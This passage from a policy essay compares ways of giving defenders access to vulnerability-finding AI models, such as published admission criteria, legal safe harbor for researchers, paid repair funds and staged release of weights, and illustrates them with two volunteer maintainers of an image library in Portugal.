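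The model is fairly safe under this arrangement, but a clearinghouse that collects thousands of unfixed flaws becomes a very attractive target. Holders can start searching for flaws the day they get a model, while repairs take much longer, as maintainers' response to Anthropic's reports has shown.

### Legal protection

Researchers who look for flaws in other people's systems risk prosecution or a lawsuit even if they mean well. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That doesn't stop companies from suing or bind prosecutors abroad. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader protection, in which AI companies promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models in good faith.

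Woodward and Rogoyski also propose rules for reporting AI-enabled attacks, with liability protection for developers who disclose them, so that defenders don't have to rely on one firm volunteering what it knows. The July breach of Hugging Face shows why this is useful, since OpenAI had records of the attack that Hugging Face lacked. But the protection should cover only the reporting, not the damage, or a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting the attack.

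Legal protection does not give anyone access to a model, and it adds little risk of a leak. It would encourage skilled people to use the models they already have on software whose owners might otherwise threaten them with legal action. A company can promise within a day not to take such action, while a law that works across borders would take years.

### Paying people to make repairs

All of these proposals produce more findings, and maintainers already have too many. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

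Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund is the clearest attempt to deal with this. It will support patches for current flaws in widely used projects, scanning and patching methods that other projects can copy, and work to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants to organisations that help maintainers. But the grants come as credits for Claude, which don't give volunteers with day jobs more time to work on their projects. A better fund would also pay salaries for engineers who reproduce a report, write the patch and a test for it, and leave the maintainer only the final review.

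A shared harness would help those engineers work faster if small projects could afford to run it. Publishing one would also help some attackers, but it would probably add less risk than publishing a model, since open harnesses already exist.

Repairing software is worthwhile even if defenders get no head start. The work becomes more urgent when attackers get better models, and a fix made after that still protects everyone who installs it.

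### The proposals compared

Nobody has measured how often such arrangements leak, so the third column is a matter of judgement.

| Proposal | Which defenders it reaches | Risk of a leak | Who decides and answers for it | Faster than open weights catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and appeal | Those who can document their identity and work | Moderate: many accounts, but the developer can close them | The developer, with an outside reviewer for appeals | Yes: days or weeks |
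| Outside admission body | Potentially the widest range of countries | Moderate: one mistake could open several models | The body, answerable to governments | Not for current models |
| Paid research access | Academics and specialists in neglected software | Moderate: depends on laboratories' security | The funder and the developer | Yes, once there is money |
| Audits and aggregate results | None directly | Low | Auditors, or a regulator if mandatory | Yes if voluntary, no if they need a law |
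| Staged release of weights | Everyone below the threshold, approved researchers above it | High: nobody can recall a copy | The developer, using public institutes' thresholds | Only if nearly all developers take part |
| Findings instead of models | Users of whatever software the holders search | Low for the model, high for lists of unfixed flaws | The holder, an agency or a clearinghouse | Searches yes, repairs often no |
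| Legal protection | Independent researchers | Low | Companies, prosecutors and legislators | Company promises yes, laws no |
| Paid repairs and shared harnesses | Maintainers and everyone who installs their fixes | Low | Funders, while maintainers decide what to accept | Useful with or without a lead |

### Two volunteers in Portugal

To see the differences, suppose the two people who maintain the image library with the eleven-year-old flaw live in Portugal, have other jobs, and have no money for security.

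Anthropic's published criteria would give the library's maintainers the most access, and the soonest. Each maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual. Applying requires a paid plan, a passport or similar document, possibly a selfie, and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The maintainers could then use a Mythos model to find the flaw and confirm that it is real. If that took a week and the fix took two more, they would finish within four weeks, well under any recent estimate of the open-weight lag. They couldn't get help developing a full exploit, because only organisations can apply for the tier that covers it. Cost is also a problem, because they have no budget. At the price of Mythos 5.2, a search on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD run would cost roughly $6,400. Their library is far smaller, but even a tenth of that would be a noticeable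 expense.

A right of appeal would matter to them only if Anthropic said no. An outside admission body wouldn't help them in 2026, though in a few years it might spare them from applying to each developer separately. It could also protect them from another order like the one in June. A research fund wouldn't pay them, but it might pay a university medical imaging group that decides to examine the library. Audit results would help them choose a tool and estimate how many false alarms they will have to read.

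Under staged release, the two volunteers would get only models below the danger threshold, unless they counted as credentialed researchers, which they probably wouldn't. Either way, they can use GLM-5.3 today if they can pay for computers to run it.

If they do nothing, they may still receive a report from someone who has a model, but they can't know when. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was outside Glasswing's first group and objected that it had missed projects the internet depends on, according to Liverton Security. Mythos Preview did examine curl's code, but curl is famous, and hardly anyone outside the software industry has heard of most image libraries. Portugal's national cyber agency or ENISA would be more likely to pick this library if Portuguese hospitals told the agencies that they relied on it.

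Legal protection helps an outsider who finds the flaw first and is nervous about reporting it, but it does little for the volunteers, who don't need permission to test their own code. They would benefit most from an engineer paid to spend two weeks writing the fix and going through the duplicate reports. The Defender Advantage Fund could pay for the engineer's use of Claude if an organisation that helps maintainers wins a grant and then chooses the volunteers' library.

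None of this would get the fix onto the hospital workstations any sooner once the volunteers had published it.

### Where the proposals help or hinder each other

Some of these proposals depend on others. Without audits, an admission body or the people running a staged release would have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. In June, a group of security leaders who disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all agreed that any controls should follow scientific evaluation, democratic rule-making and transparency (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Delaying the publication of weights is useful only if people with early access use the time to search for and fix vulnerabilities.

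Identity checks are a problem for the many respected researchers who publish under a pseudonym, some because their government or employer would punish them. Approval can be quick for those who use their own name. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who was approved by the afternoon after applying that way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would go further and make every use of the most capable systems traceable to an accountable party. Location can also be a barrier, since Anthropic can ban accounts that try to use its service from an unsupported place, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. This shuts out a maintainer in Russia, for example.

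A university or an open-source foundation could check a pseudonymous researcher's identity, vouch for them, and reveal their name only if there is evidence of misuse. This would require the developer to trust the institution's checks and the researcher to trust it to keep their name secret. It seems worth trying, at least in the lowest tier, for people with a long public record under one pseudonym.

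Monitoring also conflicts with confidential disclosure. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to let it retain their data, so it may hold details of an unfixed flaw before the software's maker knows about it. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control, which would help companies more than volunteers.

The conflict over open weights is harder to resolve. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that depend on foreign models to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and to keep a capable open-weight model on their own machines in case both cut them off. After June, that is sensible advice for Portugal. But it requires someone to publish the weights, and a more capable model is more useful both to a Portuguese agency as a fallback and to people attacking Portuguese hospitals.
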